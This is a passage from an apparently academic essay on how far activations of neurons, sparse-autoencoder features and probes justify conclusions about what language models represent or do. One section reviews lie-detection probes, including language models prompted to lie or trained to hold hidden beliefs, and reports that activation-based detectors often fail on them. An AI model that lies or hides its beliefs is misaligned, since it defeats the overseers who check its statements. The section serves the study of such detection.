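The same was true of neurons other than 221. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing whether a set held the sentences that most activated a neuron or a random selection. Both found a pattern in 80% of the neurons' sets, compared with 14% of the random sets. But the patterns changed with the dataset, and neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns each.

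Hutzler's proposal handles part of this quite well. A very high activation of neuron 221 may be a sign of a song title among Quora questions and of a date among Wikipedia sentences, so the probabilities should come from the kind of text the network is processing. Poldrack objected that researchers seldom have data from the same task, but this is much less of a problem for a network, because anyone can run it on another 100,000 Quora questions and count how often a very high activation coincides with a song title. Restricting the text can therefore justify the predictive inference, as long as the person using the label knows what kind of text the network is processing. A model used by the public receives questions, stories and lists of dates in unknown proportions, so it may not be obvious which counts to use.

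Restricting the claim to one kind of text is less helpful for defending the conclusion about function. A defender could say, in the spirit of Klein's view of brain regions, that the neuron has a different function in each context. However, Bolukbasi and colleagues also tested random directions in activation space. Both annotators found a pattern in 82% of the sets of inputs that activated these directions, about as often as for neurons. There is no reason to think that the network uses a random direction, so a clear pattern in one kind of text is not enough to establish a function, even for that kind of text.

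They attribute the result to how BERT arranges sentences. Sentences with similar meanings tend to have similar activations, and each dataset occupies its own region. In any direction, some sentences have to lie furthest out, and because nearby sentences are similar, those sentences will often share a topic. They also found signs of more general patterns. Within a single dataset, a word's frequency rose or fell steadily with a neuron's activation for between 23% and 30% of the word-neuron pairs they tested. Only 7.4% of pairs showed such a trend in both the novels and one of the Wikipedia sets.

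*Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) suggests that features from sparse autoencoders have a related problem. The researchers scored labels for about 250 features at a time in each of two language models. In their most stable test, a language model used the label to tell passages that activate the feature from random ones. They varied the source of the text among general web text, Wikipedia and computer code, and measured how much of the variation in scores came from differences between features that persisted across sources. This share, which would be 1 if every feature kept its score, was 0.15 in one model and 0.41 in the other.

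Hutzler would expect some of this instability, since a feature may really respond to different things in code and in prose. But that can't explain why the share was 0.18 and 0.07 when van der Ben and colleagues only drew new examples from the same source. The average score hardly changed between sources, staying between 0.66 and 0.69 in the smaller model, so a researcher who looked only at averages wouldn't notice the instability. Someone who picked the ten features with the best labels would often have picked a different ten after another draw.

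### What top examples leave out

Even when the text stays the same, top examples are a poor basis for a reverse inference because they show neither the false-alarm rate nor the miss rate. Suppose two components are run on a million tokens, 10,000 of them from legal documents, and the 20 strongest activations of each are all on legal text. These examples don't show how often either component activates on other text or fails to activate on legal text.

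| | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Legal tokens that activate it | 9,500 | 500 |
| Other tokens that activate it | 500 | 4,500 |
| Legal tokens it misses | 5% | 95% |
| False-alarm rate | 0.05% | 0.45% |
| Likelihood ratio | 1,900 | 11 |
| Posterior for legal text | 95% | 10% |

A researcher who saw only the top 20 would label both components "legal language". The label would be right for A, but B rarely activates on legal text and is active mostly on other text. Top examples can't distinguish the two because legal text that doesn't activate B won't be among them, and the other text that does activate it may all be further down the list. The Arabic feature is a milder case. Nearly all of its strong activations are on Arabic script, but three-quarters of its weakest ones aren't.

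Bricken and colleagues note that many neurons seem to have one meaning if you look only at the examples that activate them most, but several if you include weaker activations. They therefore asked an annotator to rate how interpretable neurons and features were using examples drawn evenly from 11 levels of activation. The annotator didn't know which components were neurons and which were features. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons, where they considered anything above 8 quite interpretable.

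### How often automatic labels are wrong

A large autoencoder has too many features for people to label, so researchers mostly use a method that Steven Bills and colleagues introduced in 2023. One language model writes a label for a component, and another uses the label to predict when the component will be active. For example, in *Sparse Transformer* (2026), GPT-4o-mini described the passages that most activated a neuron, then used only that description to classify 20 new passages, ten of which activated the neuron. The average score was 0.866 for neurons in a network designed to be easy to interpret and 0.605 for neurons in an ordinary network that predicted text equally well. Guessing would score 0.5.

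Such a score combines two kinds of error. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports them separately, with an average precision of 0.85 and an average recall of 0.64. The recall means that labels fit only 64% of the examples that activated the feature. The other 36% were false alarms, where the feature was active on something its label didn't describe. The paper attributes these to labels that describe only the examples that activated the feature most strongly.

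The precision means that 85% of the examples that seemed to fit the label activated the feature. This percentage depends on how many examples in the test are active, so it doesn't show that features miss only 15% of what their labels describe. If half were active, as in the *Sparse Transformer* test, the label must have seemed to fit about 11% of the inactive examples. In ordinary text, a feature is inactive on nearly all passages. If it were active on one passage in 1,000, these figures would imply that it was active on only about 0.6% of the passages that seemed to fit its label. The scoring model's mistakes probably account for many of the apparent misses, so the true percentage should be higher. Taken at face value, the figures give a likelihood ratio of about 14, close to the pain signature's and far below the Arabic feature's 3,300.

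Labels can also be too broad. *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) says that automatic labeling systematically produces such labels, and gives the example of a feature that activates on "Tom" only after "Hello". The label "the name Tom" covers every activation but also many cases where the feature is inactive. In an informal check, the researchers had language models turn labels into exact search patterns and compared these with the activations. About half of the labels were nearly perfect, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees.

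This doesn't necessarily contradict the finding that precision is higher than recall, because the tests differ. A random passage that doesn't activate the component is unlikely to mention Tom, so a label that is too broad in this way can still get a perfect score. Detecting the error requires passages that mention Tom without "Hello". The standard test can therefore detect false alarms among weak activations but will often fail to detect misses.

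Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, looked for misses more directly. For each feature, they collected 15 passages that activated it, asked a language model to write ten new passages of the same kind, and counted how many of these activated the feature. They didn't show the model the feature's label, so a vague label couldn't cause a miss. In early trials they had also given it the automatic label, which made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They think this was because some labels were too general.

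They applied the method to Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google, using an autoencoder with about a million features. Of the 1,347 features in their sample with very good label scores (0.9 or more), 82 were active on at most half of the new passages, and 23 on at most a fifth. To check that the new passages were suitable, Tian and colleagues had people compare them with the originals. When a passage had failed to activate a feature, the annotators considered it indistinguishable from the feature's real examples 79% of the time. For passages that had activated the feature, the figure was 83%.

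On average, features in the largest autoencoders were active on 85% to 87% of the new passages, compared with 92% to 94% for features in autoencoders with 65,000 features. A miss can occur when a specific feature activates in place of a general one. For example, a feature for mathematics may be inactive on algebra because another feature is active there, much as happened with the Arabic feature on "al-". Larger autoencoders have more of these specific features, which could explain part of the decline.

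These averages may be too favorable. Tian and colleagues left out rare features and features that often stopped activating when the passage was shortened. These two exclusions removed 79% of features in the largest autoencoders. The new passages also closely resembled the feature's own examples, whereas a person who reads the label "harmful requests" will expect the feature to cover all harmful requests.

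If a feature often fails to activate when its concept is present, its inactivity is only weak evidence that the concept is absent, as was true of the nucleus accumbens in the endowment-effect study. But a moderate number of these misses barely weakens the inference from an activation to the concept. Reducing the probability of activation when the concept is present from 0.93 to 0.86 lowers the likelihood ratio by less than a tenth. False alarms weaken that inference much more.

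The scores themselves are open to some doubt. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) examined a common test in which a language model sees a passage with some tokens marked and judges whether they fit the label. In stored tests for 500 features of GPT-2, 91% of the active passages had the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that ignored the label and answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked would have been 98% accurate, compared with 84% for the language models, with active and silent examples weighted equally. Chen had to reconstruct some of the marks from the test's code, but a rule that only counted the marks did almost as well.

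So a model can score high on this test without any information from the label. Chen doesn't show that the language models took this shortcut, and the few examples that could have revealed it suggest that they mostly didn't. In another test, on ordinary text without this clue, one model's predictions correlated with the real activations at 0.33 when it saw the right labels and at 0.01 when it saw other features' labels. The labels therefore do contain information, though much less than the highest scores suggest.

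### Good labels for networks that have learned nothing

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, asked whether good label scores show that researchers have found something a network learned. They used Pythia, a family of language models with between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). For each size, they compared the trained model with the model before training, when its parameters were still random, and with versions in which they had replaced the trained parameters with random numbers of similar size. They trained autoencoders on several layers of each version, had a language model label 100 features per autoencoder, and scored the labels by whether they fit marked tokens.

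The scores for the trained and random versions were often similar, and in the largest model their curves overlapped. As a control, Heap and colleagues ran the trained model but replaced each token with a new random vector every time the token occurred, and label scores fell almost to chance.

The control suggests why the random networks did so well. Even with random parameters, a network gives a token the same representation each time it enters, and the later layers preserve some of that regularity. An autoencoder can then find a direction that is active on one word. One feature of an untrained model was active on the word "trainers", and the first part of its automatic label was "Nouns denoting people who train others". But its top examples included Asics trainers, which are shoes, so the feature was tracking the word regardless of its meaning, and the meaning in the label came from the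 labeling model.

This feature would still support a predictive reverse inference, because its activation is a good sign that the word "trainers" is present. It would not support a conclusion about function, since a network with random parameters hasn't learned to do anything with the word. Label scores measure how well activations match a property of the text, and they can be high even in a random network.

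Heap and colleagues don't claim that the features of trained networks are meaningless. They found that features in the trained models' later layers were active on a wider range of words, while those in the random versions were mostly active on one or a few. Some of the trained features were active on many words and still had accurate labels. The gap in scores was also larger in small models, which fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues. They shuffled the parameters of their one-layer model and found many features for single words, but couldn't make much sense of the rest.

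*SAEBench* (2025), a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders, includes a follow-up on the one-billion-parameter version of Pythia. Label scores were again only slightly higher for the trained model than for the random one. But the trained model did significantly better on most of the tests for specific, known concepts. Some of that advantage may come from the model and not the autoencoder, since a simple decoder on the model's own activations reached 94% accuracy for the trained model and 84% for the random one. The random model scored higher on one test that involves removing concepts. So other tests can detect a difference that barely shows in label scores, though their results don't all agree.

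Training the network doesn't remove the problem if the directions are random. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a trained Gemma model but fixed parts of the autoencoder at random values, or kept them close to their starting values. Labels for these autoencoders scored 0.87, compared with 0.90 for fully trained ones. This result resembles the one for random directions in BERT, although some of these autoencoders could still learn which inputs should activate each feature. Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data from 3,200 known directions. In their more realistic version, three of the four kinds of autoencoder accounted for 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions.

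Another check is to train several autoencoders on the same network from different random starting points and see which features recur. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that features from a random version of GPT-2 could have high label scores but didn't recur across autoencoders, and proposes testing for stability as well. This would exclude many accidental features, but a stable feature could still reflect a regularity in the text that the network never uses. That is why Bricken and colleagues also changed the Arabic feature's activation and observed the effect on the output.

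## Probes, interventions and the step from detection to function

When single brain regions proved unselective, some defenders of reverse inference turned to patterns across many voxels. Researchers can do the same with a neural network by training a probe, a decoder applied to the network's activations instead of a brain scan. To train a linear probe for truth, for example, they run the network on statements they have labeled true or false and record the activations at one layer. They then fit a weight for each activation, without changing the network, and test the probe on new statements.

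Nathan and Del Pinal's defense of decoders partly carries over to probes, because it requires only a reliable association between a pattern and a process, and researchers can measure a probe's hits and false alarms on as many inputs as they like. But an accurate probe may have learned the answers from its own training, or it may be tracking a property that tends to accompany the one it is labeled as detecting.

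### What a probe learns by itself

In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for whether probes memorize answers. They trained probes to name the part of speech of each word, out of 45 categories, from the activations of an early language model called ELMo. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random category, so "dog" might always count as a preposition. ELMo can't have learned these random categories, so a probe can get them right only by recognizing each word and memorizing its category. They define a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the part-of-speech task minus its accuracy on the control task.

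| Probe | Accuracy on real parts of speech | Accuracy on the control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

All three probes identify parts of speech equally well, but the one with 1,000 hidden units does almost as well on meaningless categories. Its 97.3% accuracy on parts of speech is therefore poor evidence that ELMo's activations encode them. Even the linear probe memorizes a good deal.

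The choice of measure can also change a conclusion about where a network holds some information. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%) but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes can recognize individual words more easily from the first layer, which may explain its small lead in accuracy.

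This selectivity differs from a brain region's because it compares one probe's accuracy on two tasks and does not include a false-alarm rate. A probe can have high selectivity in this sense and still be a poor sign of a particular part of speech.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the best strategy for the control task is pure memorization, because the task gives each word a single category, whereas a word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) reports that control-task accuracy dropped substantially when the probes read a random network instead of a trained one. Control-task accuracy therefore depends on the network as well as the probe.

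*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the internal workings of networks, takes high selectivity to indicate that the network "genuinely encodes the target property". This seems too strong, because the control task rules out only memorization. A probe that tracked a correlated property would also have high selectivity, since it would do well on the real labels and badly on random ones. The control is even less informative for whole statements. If each statement occurs only once, learning random labels for some statements doesn't help a probe predict the labels of new ones. Every probe would therefore score about 50% on a true-or-false control, and its selectivity would be its accuracy minus 50 points.

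### Probes for truth

In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) show how a probe can detect a correlated property instead of the intended one. They rebuilt Azaria and Mitchell's method, which uses small neural networks as probes for truth, and applied it to Meta's language model LLaMA 30b. They trained the probes on statements about topics such as cities, companies and inventions, and tested them on a topic left out of training. The best of ten probes on the last layer correctly classified 82.6% of statements about scientific facts.

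They then negated some of the facts, turning "The earth orbits the sun" into "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 40.8%, worse than guessing. It rose only to 52.6% after they added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data.

If the probe's errors were equally common for true and false statements, an answer of "true" would be moderate evidence that a plain statement is true (a likelihood ratio of 4.7) but slight evidence that a negated one is false (0.7). It's unclear what the probe was tracking, but it wasn't simply ignoring the negation, since it would then have been right about negated statements only about 17% of the time.

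Levinstein and Herrmann expect that more varied training data would produce better probes, but they doubt that those probes would isolate truth. Researchers can train a probe only on statements whose truth they know, and most of these are also widely believed, easy to verify online, or written like an encyclopedia entry. A probe that tracked "true and commonly believed" would pass nearly every test that uses such statements. It would fail on true statements that few people believe, where an independent check would be especially useful.

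Another method, contrast-consistent search, which Burns and colleagues introduced in 2022, needs no labels. It trains a probe on pairs of a statement and its negation, and requires only that the probe's two outputs for each pair add up to about 1 and lie far from 0.5. Levinstein and Herrmann got accuracies between 50% and 57% with it. On the last layer, the probe's average output was 0.968 for statements without a negation and 0.035 for negated ones, so it had met both requirements mostly by detecting the negation.

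They argue that better engineering can't fully solve this, because consistency doesn't single out truth. For any statement x and any property P:

Pr(x is true and has P) + Pr(x is false or lacks P) = 1

If P is "commonly believed", a probe that tracks "true and commonly believed" can be just as consistent as one that tracks truth.

More recent probes have similar problems. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight lie-detection probes on 8,916 answers from three language models playing characters who reject well-known facts, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the probes failed, particularly when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. This comparison is probably harder because a probe can't succeed by detecting which character the model is playing. It resembles Hutzler's restriction to a single task.

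In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and verified those beliefs from the models' written reasoning. When a prompt led models to lie, the detectors generally did better on more capable models, but every detector that used activations did much worse on the 13 trained models. As with the pain signature, a good likelihood ratio in one setting did not reliably predict a good one in another.

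Even a probe that tracked truth perfectly would not show what the network does with the information. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by reversing the advice of an uncle who is always wrong. The forecasts are accurate, but the uncle doesn't believe them, because he invests according to his own predictions. Following a proposal by Harding, they say that a pattern represents a property only if it carries information about the property, the network uses the pattern to do its task, and the pattern can sometimes misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy is evidence only for the first condition. Weiskopf made much the same objection to drawing conclusions about function from decoders.

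### Changing a component and measuring the output

Researchers can intervene on a component to find out whether a network uses it. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) provides a test case. After "The keys on the cabinet", a language model should assign a higher probability to "are" than to "is", and the difference between the probabilities of plural and singular verbs measures how well it does this. Suppose a component is active after plural subjects, and someone has labeled it "plural subject".

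| Intervention | What researchers change | What they should see if the label describes the function |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | They set the component's activation to zero, or to its average over many texts, while the model reads "The keys on the cabinet" | A weaker preference for "are" |
| Patching | They replace its activation on that text with its activation on "The key on the cabinet" | A shift toward "is" |
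| Steering | They raise its activation while the model reads "The key on the cabinet" | A shift toward "are" |

If intervening on the component didn't change the verb, that would count against the label. Equal damage to unrelated abilities, such as naming capital cities, would also count against it, because the component might then be doing something that every task requires. Researchers also need to intervene on other components for comparison, since a large enough change almost anywhere could disrupt the output.

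### Features that track inputs and features that change outputs

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, tested whether labels based on inputs also describe effects. They sampled about 12,000 components (neurons and autoencoder features) from four language models and compared three kinds of label. The first came from the texts that most activated the component. The second came from the tokens whose probability rose or fell most when the researchers amplified the component. The third came from the tokens that the component's direction would promote if it fed straight into the model's final step.

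The researchers tested each label in two ways. For the input test, a language model used the label to write five sentences that should activate the component and five that should not, and the label passed if the component's average activation was higher on the first five. For the output test, the researchers amplified the component while the model being studied continued phrases such as "I think", and did the same with two random components. Another language model then had to pick which of the three sets of texts matched the label, so it would be right a third of the time by guessing.

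Labels based on inputs usually did better on the input test and worse on the output test, often by margins of up to 15% to 30%. Labels that combined both kinds of information did best overall. In one example, a feature was active mainly on text about business competition, but amplifying it made the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes talk of war in a commercial setting, as in "trade war". A label based on inputs alone would have left out the feature's effect on what the model writes.

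Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, measured the difference between detection and function for individual features. They took 100 features from each layer of two Gemma 2 models, 2,600 from the smaller and 4,200 from the larger, and listed the 20 tokens that each feature's direction most promotes. A feature's input score is the share of its most strongly activating tokens that appear on this list. To get its output score, they amplified the feature while the model processed the prompt "In my experience," and measured how much more probable the listed tokens became.

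Features rarely had both a high input score and a high output score. Those in early layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero, while those in late layers tended to show the reverse. One early feature, active on the word "primary", had an input score of 0.82 but an output score of 0.000005. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school". A late feature that promotes the word "hair" had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it produced a fluent sentence about a girl whose hair was a mess.

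These scores are narrower than their names suggest. A feature could become active whenever hair is about to be mentioned and still have an input score of 0, because the preceding words aren't "hair". A feature in an early layer could be essential to later computations without directly promoting any of its 20 tokens. In the middle layers both scores were low, which may mean that features there pass information along. So a low output score is evidence against a feature directly promoting its tokens, but the feature may have another function.

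The output score helped Arad and colleagues choose features to steer with. Texts contained an average of 1.1 to 1.4 of the promoted tokens when they kept only features with output scores of at least 0.9, compared with 0.5 to 0.6 without selection. Some improvement was to be expected, because the score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens.

AxBench, a public test of steering methods, provides a more independent check. Selected features scored nearly three times as high on it as autoencoder features had in earlier research. But Arad and colleagues' own unselected features also beat the earlier scores. Within their runs, selection clearly improved the average score, though by less than threefold, from 0.293 to 0.546 at one layer and from 0.387 to 0.470 at another.

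Studies from 2026 mostly support the distinction. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (2026) found, across several tasks and steering methods, that the features most strongly correlated with a behavior were not the best set for producing it. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) examined features whose labels describe a model saying that it is an AI. Steering with these features made one model switch to a contemplative voice and another switch to writing as "we". They conclude that the label describes when the feature is active and doesn't identify what it causes.

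An effect in one context may not hold in another. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering sometimes moved the output opposite to the intended direction. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) adds that steering one feature usually changes others. A single successful demonstration is therefore weak evidence that a feature has a general function.

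### Language-selective units

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2024) takes its method directly from brain imaging. Neuroscientists find a person's language regions with a "localizer", an experiment that compares activity during sentences with activity during lists of made-up words. AlKhamissi and colleagues gave 18 language models 240 sentences and 240 lists of made-up words, each 12 words long. For every unit in the output of each layer, they calculated a t-statistic, which divides the difference in average activation between the two conditions by a measure of how much the activations vary. They called the highest-scoring units the model's language network.

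They then ablated these units in ten models by setting their activations to zero. Removing the top 0.125% (about 164 units in a model with 131,072) clearly lowered scores on three language tests, while removing the same number of random units had little effect (standardized effect sizes of 0.8 and 0.1). With the top 1% removed, models that had correctly completed "The quick brown fox" produced gibberish. With 1% of random units removed, they still wrote "jumps over the lazy dog", though one wrote "lamb" instead of "dog".

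The ablation shows more than the localizer could, because removing units that merely accompanied language processing should not have done so much damage. But it doesn't establish that the units' function is specific to language. In people, damage to the language regions can leave arithmetic and reasoning largely intact. AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge that they can't show such a separation in language models, since a model that can't read the question will fail at every task presented in words. In a news report by Peterse (2025), co-author Martin Schrimpf suggests that the damaged model could probably still work well on everything else, but says they didn't test this.

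Hanna and colleagues also object that the ablation may simply have broken the model. Some units have activations up to 20 times as large as others in the same layer, and even recording these activations imprecisely can ruin a model's performance. They argue that the localizer tends to select such units because of their size. But size alone doesn't make a unit more likely to be selected, since multiplying all of its activations by 20 would leave its t-statistic unchanged. Some of the selected units could still have unusually large activations, and random units are a poor control for that. A better control would remove units that have activations of similar size but don't distinguish sentences from non-words.

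The same method worked less well for other abilities. AlKhamissi and colleagues also used localizers for theory of mind, the ability to reason about what other people believe, and for demanding tasks such as hard arithmetic. They found signs of specialized units for theory of mind in only four of ten models, and for demanding tasks in only three.

A follow-up by some of the same researchers, *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), reported more negative results. It tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, ablating the 1% of units that a localizer ranked highest, the 1% it ranked lowest, or a random 1%. Ablating the highest-ranked units did not reduce performance significantly more than both of the other ablations. On one mathematics test, ablating the lowest-ranked units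 reduced performance the most. Ablating units from the arithmetic localizer also impaired performance on theory-of-mind tasks more than ablating units from the theory-of-mind localizer did.

The theory-of-mind units were much more active on stories about false beliefs than on similar stories about outdated photographs, which would naturally have suggested that their function was to reason about beliefs. Only the interventions revealed that this reverse inference fails. But the localizer used only ten stories of each kind, so it may have selected the units poorly. The follow-up also didn't repeat the comparison between sentences and non-words, so it doesn't overturn the result for language.

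Later results are more encouraging but not conclusive. *On Emergent Social World Models* (2026) combined several localizers in 20 models and reported that theory-of-mind units were generally more involved in understanding what speakers imply than the least active units were. In *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units*, Kryvosheieva, de Varda and colleagues localized units for 67 grammatical phenomena in seven models and reported that these units causally support the models' performance.

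*When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026) used a better design for testing specificity. In 17 models, the researchers ablated the neurons selected for Chinese or English and tested both languages each time. Overall, ablation hurt the targeted language more than the other in every model, which general damage can't easily explain. But the researchers had ranked the neurons by an estimate of how much changing each one would affect the model's predictions, and they note that a neuron can be highly active for a language without being important for it. The asymmetry they had found between Chinese and English also reversed with a different ranking method. Comparing two languages also doesn't show that any units are specific to language as opposed to reasoning.

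### When interventions mislead

Ablating a component can damage a network for reasons unrelated to the component's function. As Hanna and colleagues explain, activations are rarely exactly zero, so setting one to zero may put the network into a state it never enters in normal use. Later layers then receive values unlike any in training, and may fail even if the component contributed nothing to the task. Replacing the activation with its average is less harmful but can still create an unusual state. Patching uses the component's actual value on another input, but that value and the activations in the rest of the network may form a combination that no single input would produce.

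Ablation can also miss a component's real function because other components act as backups. Suppose two components both detect plural subjects, and the model writes "are" if either one is active. Removing either one alone changes nothing, but removing both destroys the ability. Someone who tested them separately would conclude that neither matters.

*Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports that ablating single units that distinguished grammatical words such as "the" from content words barely changed the model's predictions, but ablating units together had a larger effect than the sum of their separate effects. The researchers conclude that many units carry the same information, and recommend ablating the direction they share. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen likewise found three features that could be suppressed one at a time without harm, but suppressing all three made the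 model fill its output with placeholder text, even on unrelated tasks. The joint test showed that the features mattered, but it didn't isolate a specific function.

Networks may also compensate for damage. *A Study of Crosslinguistic Influence in Language Models* (2026) found that removing a large set of grammar neurons lowered accuracy by only about 3%, and it uses this kind of self-repair to help interpret its ablation results.

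Hanna and colleagues deal with some of these problems by looking for circuits. A circuit is a small set of connections that can do a task when everything outside it carries activations from a different input. This tests whether the connections are enough for the task, whereas ablation tests whether the network needs them. They measure how well the circuit works by:

F = (m_C − m_0) / (m − m_0)

Here m is the whole model's performance, m_0 is its performance when every activation comes from the other input, and m_C is its performance when only the circuit carries the right activations. If m is 0.8, m_0 is 0 and m_C is 0.7, then F is 0.875, so the circuit recovers 87.5% of the model's performance.

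They looked for circuits with F of at least 0.85 on ten tasks in five models. Five tasks concerned grammar and word meaning, and the other five facts, reasoning and keeping track of a situation. If language models had a single language network, circuits for the first group should have shared many connections. The typical overlap within the first group was only 0.15, compared with 0.11 between the two groups, on a scale where 1 would mean identical circuits. But circuits for one language task performed other language tasks better than the rest. Whether there is a "language network" therefore depends partly on whether we compare circuits by their connections or by the tasks they can do.

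### Rescue or replacement

The result of an intervention is also uncertain evidence about function. Suppose that removing a component with a certain function impairs the matching task 60% of the time, with backup components hiding the effect in the other cases, and that removing a component without that function impairs the task 10% of the time through general damage. An impairment then favors the function by a factor of 6, and no impairment counts against it by a factor of 2.25. Testing unrelated tasks as well would help rule out general damage and make an impairment stronger evidence.

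This reasoning has the same form as reverse inference but uses different evidence. The researcher infers a component's function from what happens when it is changed, and uses activation only to choose which component to test. For conclusions about function, interventions therefore replace reverse inference more than they justify it. Activation serves only as a source of hypotheses, as in Calzavarini and Cevolani's weak version, and the theory-of-mind units show that it can be a poor one.

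Interventions do not justify the predictive inference either. Steering might show that a component makes a model write about hair, but using the component to detect that topic also requires knowing how often it is active on other text. This false-alarm rate has to be measured by observing activations.

Reverse inference is stronger when researchers have both kinds of evidence. If they have shown that a component performs a certain function and is rarely active otherwise, its activation on a new input is a reason to think that it is performing that function again. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* similarly concludes that activity in its redundant units indicates that the model is using the information they share, even though no single unit is necessary. The inference assumes that the component plays the same role on the new input as it did in the experiments. Researchers could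 check this by intervening again, but then they would no longer need the reverse inference. It is most useful when a model handles too many inputs to intervene on each one.
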